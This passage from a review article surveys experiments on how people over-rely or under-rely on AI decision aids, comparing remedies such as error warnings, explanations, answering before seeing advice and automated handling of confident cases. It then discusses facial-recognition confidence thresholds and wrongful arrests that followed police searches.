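| 3 | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. Their first experiment does not establish this, because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people given no information, but only in the second half of the assisted images.

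The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made almost no difference to people using the AI in the third. The two results are compatible, and combining them with more weight on the more precise one gives a reduction of about nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Even with the warning, people using the AI in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these images as people who never had it.

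The researchers also argue that the warning in the third experiment stopped people from copying the AI's error after the AI was switched off. They reason that the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI, while the warned group did not. But the relevant comparison is between the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference was not significant either. A drop from 24% to 15% is plausible but uncertain.

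People realised without being warned that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, those given no information estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed much of its wrong advice. Most unwarned participants in the other two experiments also said they had noticed errors. People evidently knew roughly how often the AI failed but had not identified the kind of image it got wrong.

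The warnings seem to have done little harm when the AI was right. In the third experiment, warned people misclassified 5% of the other hard images, which had the opposite 40:60 split, while unwarned people misclassified 3%. But anyone who looked carefully could classify most images without help, so a person who ignored correct advice usually reached the same answer. The same warning could do more harm on a task where people depend on the AI. Each online session took about 14 minutes, so the results don't show whether the warnings would still have an effect the next day. The researchers also didn't vary the time available or show participants how confident the AI was in each recommendation.

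### Reminders of responsibility

Organisations often tell staff that they remain responsible for decisions made with an aid. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared such a reminder with information about errors. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as personnel managers and pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with at most ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants but overrated two of the ten and underrated one. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

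All participants read basic instructions. One group also read how the AI produced its ratings and that similar systems make errors, and was instructed to check all relevant information. Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and legally required to verify the ratings, and that they would answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Error information | Responsibility |
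|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

For the first job, people who read about errors opened significantly more detail pages than the basic group did. For the second, they opened significantly more transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations, but these transcripts did not contain the evidence of the dashboard's mistakes. Reminding people of their responsibility did not significantly increase checking. Kupfer and colleagues had expected the reminder to help because people in earlier research made better decisions when they knew they were responsible.

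Neither instruction helped people choose better applicants, but there was little room to improve, since people with basic instructions already picked more than four of the best five. Those who read about errors rated their own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 in the basic group. A warning may therefore make people more confident without improving their accuracy.

The error-information group opened more pages than the basic group but did not spend more time on them in total, so the extra clicking does not necessarily mean more careful reading. The average times on the pages below the opening screen add up to about 231 seconds for the error-information group and 310 for the basic group on the first job, and about 337 and 344 on the second.

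Reminders of responsibility may still be useful despite these results. The reminder made people feel more responsible, but they faced only a few questions afterwards, whereas a real manager may have to defend a decision to an applicant or a court. Kupfer and colleagues compared each of the two instructions with the basic one, and the difference between the two may be due to chance. They did not test whether either effect lasted beyond the session, or whether it would hold under tighter time limits or when ratings came with a stated confidence.

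### Practice with an aid's errors

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from reading that it can fail. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people who had read about an AI's limitations still followed its wrong recommendations. People whose first impression of the AI was bad were more reluctant to accept its advice.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested how an early failure affected people who had to check an aid's work for up to two hours. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see each reading for ten seconds.

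For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid was then right five or 20 times in a row before giving a final wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure (4.5%) accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.5%). Only 11 students made this error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect.

The early failure also led students to check more of the readings they needed. Among those who worked for the full two hours, students who had seen the failure looked at 97.4% of these readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted throughout the session, although the students who had seen the failure slowly regained trust in the aid. The failure did not measurably increase the time they spent checking.

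Their extra caution was reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, puts the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong at

(wrong diagnoses so far + 1) / (all diagnoses so far + 2).

After 20 right diagnoses, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is about 4.5%. Adding one wrong diagnosis to those 20 nearly doubles the estimate, to 8.7%, so someone who has seen a failure has more reason to keep checking.

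The result agrees with an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) on essentially the same task. As Manzey and colleagues summarise it, about 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

Practice does not protect people who check without paying attention. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at every reading they needed. The other five had looked at them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. In the paper's first experiment, people who caught the aid's error had spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it had not. Because a record of clicks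 cannot show whether people took a reading in, trainers should ask them what it was and whether it fits the advice.

The comparison covers only wrong diagnoses at the end, so it does not show whether the early failure made people reject correct ones. The students had other tasks while a clock showed how long each fault had lasted, but the researchers did not vary the time pressure. The aid also gave no confidence signal. Someone who has seen an aid fail might pay more attention to a low-confidence warning, or might distrust every diagnosis equally.

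People will rarely learn this lesson just from using an accurate aid. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, a person who practises on 50 ordinary cases has about a 61% chance of seeing no error at all. A trainer can insert errors, but must then explain how rare they are in real use. Suppose a trainee with a d′ of 1 practises on a two-choice task in which 20% of the advice is wrong, and learns the best response bias for that rate. If she keeps that bias with an aid that is wrong 1% of the time, she will reject about 29 of 990 right recommendations and only two of ten wrong ones. She will make about 37 mistakes in 1,000 cases, compared with ten if she accepted everything. The harm is much smaller if the training teaches her to check advice she doubts rather than reject it.

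### Courses and feedback

Longer courses do not fully protect people from wrong advice. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on language models, yet their diagnostic scores were still much lower when the recommendations were flawed. But the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have prevented an even larger drop.

Feedback could teach people how accurate they are and what a confidence signal means. Li and Steyvers's participants and the uninhabited-vehicle operators received feedback after every decision, yet neither group made full use of the confidence signals. Neither experiment included people without feedback, so the results do not show how much feedback helped.

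Feedback is also a slow way to learn some of what users need to know. Suppose the aid's low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time. A beginner would need to learn the outcomes of about 370 low-confidence cases to estimate that figure to within five percentage points. A trainer who already has those records can tell her the figure. Feedback on her own answers is harder to replace, because she can't learn her own accuracy from other people's records. A short test without the aid, at the speed the job requires, would give her at least a rough estimate to compare with the aid's accuracy.

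## Displays and procedures that reduce the errors

An organisation without time to train people can still change what an aid shows them and the order in which they work. These changes range from adding information to the screen to letting software decide some cases without a person. A fair test of any such change has to measure over-reliance, under-reliance and the time spent.

### Showing the aid's reasons

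A person who can see how an aid produced its advice may spot the step that went wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their experiment on confidence labels. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one. The sparse display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The full display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each count, with bar charts of the scores it had calculated. Symbols above the bars showed the conditions, such as rain, that the aid had included. If the aid had left out a condition, its symbol was missing, and if the aid had got the condition's effect wrong, the chart showed the wrong number.

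| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |

At these rates, students chose correctly on about 82.5 of 100 missions with the sparse display, no better than they did in practice without the aid. With the full display, they chose correctly on about 86.5. Almost all of the gain came from accepting correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected. The full display reduced under-reliance and saved a second per decision, but it barely changed over-reliance, even though the aid's mistakes were visible on the screen.

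Tatasciore and colleagues describe the change in c as a greater bias towards agreeing with the aid. This was an improvement for these students, who still agreed less readily than they should have. With 75% of the advice right, the best response bias is −0.61 at a sensitivity of 1.81 and −0.51 at 2.15. The same shift would do harm among people who already agree too readily. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent aid rejected wrong advice less often and had lower sensitivity.

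The students may have caught so few extra errors because they didn't compare the charts with the map closely enough. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which the paper also cites, a fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Errors in the students' task were also hard to interpret, because on a tenth of the missions with right advice, the aid had made a mistake that did not affect its recommendation. A student who found a mistake still had to work out whether it made the advice wrong.

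### Written explanations

A language model can add a fluent explanation to any answer, right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

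The explanations did not make people more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and in an exploratory analysis this increase appeared at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People also took much longer to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations. The timer started only when the whole text had appeared, so the explanations added more time than the experiment measured.

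In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues make the stronger claim that explanations can increase negative consultations. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's input so that the AI was wrong half the time. In their statistical model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People in the model who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held these views gave up more right answers.

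The direct comparison between the groups is much weaker. The correlation that Matschak and colleagues report suggests that people with explanations gave up about 0.3 more right answers over the twelve cars than people without them, with a margin of error of about 0.4. The ratings of competence and responsibility also came after the task, so people might have rated the AI as competent because they had followed it.

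Explanations helped in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty people in four equal groups each answered ten logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right six times out of ten.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
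|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and only the people who saw them did better than the AI alone. The same kind of explanation brought no clear benefit in an experiment where 100 people worked on visual pattern puzzles. Those without the AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the kinds of support. People who saw a language model's explanation recovered from only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although this difference could have been due to chance.

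Fok and Weld's point about verification may explain the contrast. A reader can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, but to check a description of a visual pattern she has to look at the picture again and redo most of the work. This does not explain why the experts' explanations helped so much less than the language model's. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

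### Showing a state instead of an order

An aid can report a condition and leave the response to the person, or it can recommend a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in simulated flights with ice on the aircraft, which McGuirl and Sarter also studied later. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it.

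Accurate information on either a status display or a command display helped the pilots handle icing. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots without an aid, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and while choosing she may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as it would with ice there. If the display gives her an order instead, she can carry it out without considering where the ice is. This is a likely reason for the difference, and it also means that pilots need more time to act on a status display.

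Because of that price, perfect reliability is probably too strict a condition. Suppose that a right command raises the chance of a safe recovery by 12 points compared with no aid, and a right status report raises it by 10. A wrong command lowers it by 40 points and a wrong status report by 20. If the aid is right with probability p, the command display is better when

12p − 40(1 − p) > 10p − 20(1 − p),

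which is true when p is above about 0.91. These numbers are invented, and with only nine pilots in each group, the experiment could not have measured the real ones precisely. But they show what a designer needs to know. If a right command helps no more than a right status report, the status display is better at any reliability below 100%. If people have so little time that they cannot work out a response for themselves, an order may be worth its risks.

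Status displays reduce the harm from over-reliance but do not remove it, since wrong status reports also made pilots perform worse than those without an aid. If a display wrongly reports ice, the pilot can choose the right response for ice when there is none.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who answers before seeing the AI's advice has her own opinion to compare with it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether answering first protects people from wrong advice.

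In their first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read witness statements and judged how likely each of three defendants was to be guilty. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating in the last case contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before confirming or changing the AI's rating, and the other half gave theirs afterwards.

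| Right on the case where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| In their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| When confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

The 29-point gap in people's own judgements measures how much the wrong advice harmed those who saw it before judging, because the people who judged first had not yet seen it. The practical benefit of answering first depends on what people decide after seeing the advice. In those decisions, the gap was only 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15.

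Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first, and 15 of the 76 others, fully accepted the AI's wrong rating. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and the counts imply that 32 of the 74 settled on "medium". Some of these had been unsure from the start, but others had evidently given up a correct judgement for a compromise. Counting only full agreement with the AI would miss these compromises.

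A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, also found no benefit from judging first. The AI's advice was wrong in three of the cases. When people confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first were right on all three, compared with 30% of the others.

Agudo and colleagues describe a better result by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its answer did better than people who saw it at once. They also followed the AI less often, although they still followed it sometimes.

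Differences in screen design may explain part of the disagreement. Agudo and colleagues copied a system used in Catalan prisons, in which officials press one button to confirm the AI's rating or another to modify it. Even people who had already given their own judgement then had to start from the AI's rating and take an extra step to change it. A screen that keeps the person's own answer unless she changes it might protect her better, though neither experiment compared the two designs.

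### What answering first costs

The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people treated sick aliens, provides the best figures for how much time these measures take. An alien's best medicine scored 1 point, a less effective one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The table shows the results for people under time pressure.

| | Advice shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per patient | 41 | 55 |
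| Wrong or second-best advice followed | 59% | 44% |
| Average score per patient | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 15 percentage points but took a third longer, and the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. Without time pressure, neither over-reliance nor the time per patient (76 and 79 seconds) differed significantly.

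At these speeds, someone who sees the advice immediately treats about 29 patients in 20 minutes and scores 21.7 of 29.3 possible points. Someone who answers before seeing it treats about 22 and scores 16.6 of 21.8. The person who answers first loses 2.4 fewer points through poor choices but scores 5.1 fewer points overall because they treat fewer patients. Answering first is worthwhile only if losing a point does more than about twice as much harm as gaining one does good. If the number of patients is fixed and there is time to treat them all, even a small gain in accuracy may justify the extra 14 seconds per patient.

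Answering before seeing the AI's advice may suit some people and cases better than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at people who worked under time pressure and saw a mix of formats. Those who tended to over-rely on the AI scored about 70% on hard cases when they answered first, compared with 55% when they saw the advice immediately. The others were about as accurate either way, and answering first mostly slowed them down. A developer could therefore ask for a first answer only on hard cases and from users who have been following too much wrong advice.

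Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also increase under-reliance. Swaroop and colleagues warn that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer. They also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied less on the AI when they had little time to reconsider their first answer. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, everyone answered first, and people kept their own answers too often. An organisation whose staff already trust their own answers too much has little reason to add this step.

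Agudo and colleagues propose a larger change, in which the person would decide, the AI would give a second opinion that warns of possible mistakes, and another person or a committee would settle any disagreement. If a person is right 80% of the time and an aid is right 90% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% of cases. If another person, also right 80% of the time, settles those cases independently, the final answer is right about 93% of the time. That is three points better than following the aid alone, and it would take about a quarter of the other person's working time. Errors that people and the aid share would reduce the gain, because nobody would review them.

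### Forced pauses and advice on request

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is one kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. A developer can also delay the advice for some seconds or show it only when the person asks for it. The theory is that people accept advice by quick intuition unless something interrupts them and makes them reason more carefully.

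Swaroop and colleagues report that, in Buçinca's experiment, cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, more than people with a low one. This is a drawback, because people who dislike effort are presumably the most likely to accept advice unchecked. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant link between need for cognition and over-reliance in their own experiments. They suggest that their puzzles felt like a game and motivated everyone, and that such unfamiliar puzzles may make people reason carefully with or without a forcing step.

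A pause gives people time to look at the evidence, but they may not use that time. Zhang and colleagues imposed a ten-second countdown on all participants in their income task, so its effect is unknown. Pausing for ten seconds on each of 1,000 cases would also add two hours and 47 minutes. The invented aid flags 135 of 1,000 recommendations, so pausing only on flagged advice would take 22 minutes and cover 40 of the 50 errors. It would not help with the ten confident errors, and people might come to resent or ignore the pauses, as they do frequent warnings.

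Advice on request reduces over-reliance only if people sometimes choose not to ask. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people usually asked, probably because they knew so little about the details. Someone who can do the task herself may ask less often, which would save her the time of reading advice she does not need. But she would also miss advice that could have corrected her when she was confident but wrong.

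### Withholding uncertain advice

If an operator is more accurate than the aid on its low-confidence cases, then under the follow-or-reject rule she should keep her own answer whenever the two disagree. The developer can apply the rule for her by hiding the aid's advice on those cases, which keeps it from misleading her and saves her the time of reading it.

Swaroop and colleagues describe two tests of this approach. Noti and Chen (2022) trained software to predict when an AI was more likely than a person to be right about whether a defendant would reoffend, and showed the AI's recommendation only in those cases. This improved the final decisions. Ma and colleagues (2023) found similar results for predictions of income. In both, the software had to estimate the person's accuracy as well as the AI's. A developer who withholds advice just because the AI's confidence is low would also withhold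 it from beginners, whose own answers may be worse than the AI's.

Even a skilled operator loses the chance to use the aid's agreement or disagreement to decide which of her own answers to check.

Withholding some advice may also make people trust the rest too much. Noti and Chen found that people relied on recommendations more when they saw them less often. Similarly, Swaroop and colleagues found that, without time pressure, people who saw immediate advice on only some cases followed more of its errors than people who saw it on every case. The difference disappeared under time pressure, when people already over-relied more.

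People also need to know why there is no advice. If the screen is blank, a user cannot tell whether the aid has no reliable answer, has found nothing wrong, or is broken. A message that the aid has no reliable answer would prevent that confusion and give the user a reason to spend longer on the case.

### Dividing cases between people and software

The most radical remedy is to remove people from the cases where they are likely to make the result worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for choosing those cases and tests it on fact-checking. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, and an AI gave a calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

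The researchers first measured V(x), the share of statements that people classified correctly when they saw the estimate x. Software that always picks the likelier answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so it should decide a case without a person whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

Suppose people judge 88% of statements correctly when they see that the software's confidence is 95%. The software alone would judge 95% of those statements correctly, so it should decide them. If people are right 72% of the time when they see a confidence of 60%, they should decide those cases themselves.

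In the experiment, people were significantly less accurate than the AI when its estimates were close to 0 or 1, and would have done better by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge, since people gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own impressions. People also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

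V(x) also shows whether a developer should hide part of the estimate to keep people alert. The measured curve was convex, which means that for any two estimates x₁ and x₂

V((x₁ + x₂)/2) ≤ ½V(x₁) + ½V(x₂).

People therefore do at least as well when they see both exact estimates as when they see only their average. In cases that people decide, the best policy is to show them all the information the AI has.

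Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on people. The best policy let software decide the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate on the uncertain cases worked about equally well. When people had to decide every case, they did significantly better with the estimates than without them. Reducing the estimates to three levels, as in a graded alarm, made no measurable difference. The method had predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 percentage points.

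These results suggest that almost all of the AI's value came from identifying the cases people could leave alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI reduces under-reliance on confident advice, because nobody can reject that advice, and saves all the time people would have spent on it. In the uninhabited-vehicle task, this division would leave the operator with half of the missions and save her nearly nine minutes in every 100.

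### Confident errors that nobody checks

If the software's confident recommendations are accepted automatically, nobody sees the ones that are wrong. In every 100 missions, the vehicle operators caught about three "highly confident" errors but rejected about four right recommendations with the same label, so automation would have gotten only about one more mission right. Keeping the operators would have been better if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

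The visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* show the same trade-off. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. In every 100 puzzles, people would have rejected 11 or 12 fewer right AI answers but corrected two or three fewer wrong ones. Nobody worked under this policy, and the calculation reused answers that people had given while they could see the AI's probabilities.

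Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on which errors do the most damage. Agarwal and colleagues aimed to maximise the number of correct classifications, which treats all errors as equally bad, though they note that their method can serve other aims. They also recognise that a society may prefer people to make the final decisions. But a person who must approve every case may still miss the AI's confident errors, and may also make mistakes of her own.

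Changes in the AI's accuracy are a more serious problem. The method assumes calibrated estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest recalibrating the AI as the cases slowly change. But if the AI is confident and wrong about a new kind of case, an organisation that never looks at confident cases will not have the data to notice.

An organisation could check a random sample of the software's decisions. Suppose the software decides 10,000 cases a week and should be right on 98% of them. Staff who check 300 of these should find about six errors. If accuracy falls to 95%, they should find about 15. If they investigate whenever they find 12 or more, they would have a false alarm in about one week in 50 and detect the fall in about four weeks out of five. At a minute per case, the checks take five hours a week. Staff should judge each case before they see the software's decision, or they may repeat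 its errors. Sampling can reveal a general decline, but it does not prevent harm from errors outside the sample. Where a single error could kill someone, a person also needs to check the cases in which the software reports high confidence, with enough time to do it properly.

### Remedies by available time

The table sorts the remedies by the time available for a case or, in the last three rows, by the time available for organising the work. "Tested" means an experiment compared the remedy with an alternative, and "inferred" means the remedy follows from related results or the calculations above.

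| Time | Remedy | Error it should reduce | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Chart the aid's reasons | Under-reliance | Tested on vehicle missions with a 25-second limit |
| Seconds | Show a state instead of an order | Over-reliance | Tested in simulated flights |
| Seconds | Let software decide confident cases | Under-reliance | Tested in fact-checking, inferred for hurried work |
| Minutes | Ask for the person's answer first | Over-reliance | Tested, with conflicting results |
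| Minutes | Give an explanation that the reader can check | Both | Tested on logic questions, inferred for other tasks |
| Minutes | Impose a pause on low-confidence advice only | Over-reliance | Inferred |
| Hours | Measure people's accuracy at each level of confidence, then divide the cases | Both | Tested in fact-checking |
| Hours | Check a random sample of automated decisions | Unnoticed confident errors | Inferred |
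| Hours | Have another person settle disagreements with the aid | Both | Inferred |

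## Confidence thresholds in policing and military targeting

In most of the experiments on confidence signals, people saw how confident the aid was and decided whether that was enough. In a police force or an army, a manager has often made that decision already by setting a threshold. The software discards every result below it, and the investigator receives a name. The threshold determines how many errors the investigator will have to catch, but the investigator may not know what it was.

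According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, tests by the National Physical Laboratory found that the software used to search the UK's Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. In 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the confidence threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The higher threshold hurt investigations if the lost leads pointed to the right people, but a count of leads does not show whether they did.

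Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the NPL's false-positive rates at a lower setting. A false-positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. It was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. Other things being equal, a match at that setting is therefore much weaker evidence against a Black suspect than against a white one. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias.

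A threshold also means little outside the system it was tested on. Essex Police said it would set its live cameras to "0.6 or above", but campaigners pointed out that this figure came from tests of another company's software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes two later tests of the software Essex did use. At a threshold of 55, the software found about 89% of the people on a watchlist in the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation and 50.7% in an experiment with paid actors.

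### What a face-recognition score means

Face-recognition software turns each face into a string of numbers and calculates how close two strings are. Some programs show the result as a percentage, others on a scale up to 1,000. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and on whether the right person was among them.

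Suppose the offender is in the database with probability q, and the search finds him with probability t if he is. The database holds N images of other people, and each has a small chance f of passing the threshold. An average search then returns qt right matches and Nf wrong ones, so the share of matches that are right is

qt / (qt + Nf).

The NPL's tests of the Essex software show the effect of N. With 1,800 images on the watchlist, one in 57,000 searches for people who were not on it produced a false match. With 18,000 images, the rate was one in 5,700. The false match rate rose in proportion to the size of the watchlist, and f was about one in 103 million in both cases.

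American police search much larger collections. A Florida database called FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The table shows the share of matches that would be right if a search of that size, or a tenth of it, were as accurate as the one the NPL tested (t = 0.89):

| Images searched | Offender in the database in half of searches | Offender in the database in a tenth of searches |
|---|---|---|
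| 3.85 million | 92% | 70% |
| 38.5 million | 54% | 19% |

Every match in the table passed the same threshold. The figures are only illustrative, because they are extrapolated from different software. Blurred pictures would give worse results. A larger database is more likely to contain the offender, so searching one is not always worse for police. But an investigator who knows only the score cannot tell which cell of the table applies.

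### Arrests that followed a match

Police policies usually describe a match as a lead to investigate, but the officer who applies for a warrant may never see that caveat. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida lawsuit, Robert Dillon alleges that police arrested him for trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A sergeant had run a face search on poor surveillance images of the suspect and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". According to the complaint, the sergeant did not pass on the number of other candidates, their scores or any warning that the result was only a lead. The investigating officer copied the 93% into his warrant application, and a judge signed it. A written order in the officer's department called such results "strictly investigative leads".

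The officer also had a witness, the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. Her choice was not independent confirmation, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness who remembered that man was likely to choose him too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a match has a 54% chance of being right and the witness picks a guilty man from the photographs 80% of the time. If she would pick an innocent man only 10% of the time, her choice raises the chance of guilt to about 90%. If the innocent man is a lookalike whom she would pick 60% of the time, it rises only to about 61%.

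These are one side's allegations, and this account includes no court ruling that adopts them. If they are true, the match started the case, since nothing else connected Dillon with the restaurant. They do not establish that the officer trusted the match because it came from a machine. Dillon also alleges that the officer omitted several facts from the application: Dillon's denial, the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer, and a search that found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county. But a detective with a mistaken tip from a person might have omitted the same kinds of facts.

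A case in Reno, Nevada, offers better evidence of deference to the software. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how a casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, reportedly with "100 percent certainty". Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The police officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the licensing department and arrested him, but later testified that the arrest should never have happened and that a match needed corroboration.

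Here the officer had contrary evidence in his hand and explained it away. But he and his supervisor did intend to check the match. The supervisor had told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle Killinger's identity. The check they chose was easy for them but kept Killinger in handcuffs for several hours.

American courts have reached different results in such cases. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who allegedly identified him as a cheque fraudster from a face recognition match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge decided only that the case could continue.

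Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of a facial recognition match. In 2025, a judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Detroit nevertheless changed how it uses the technology. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to settle with Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports. Angela Lipps of Tennessee, who spent six months in jail over thefts 1,200 miles away, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. These outcomes depend both on what the officer believed about the match and on legal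 questions such as the officer's immunity.

Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. In more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. The count cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or how many wrongful arrests never became public.

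Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises findings published in November 2026 by the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, which looked beyond the cases that reached court. A match does not count as evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting on them. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the inspectors also found less experienced investigators often understood the technology's limits less well.

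The inspectors identified a small number of cases in which relying too much on a match led to inappropriate action. There may be others, because records were poor and many forces could not say how the searches had contributed to their investigations. But the known cases are a tiny share of the more than 300,000 searches that British forces request each year.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner but the crew rejected its output.

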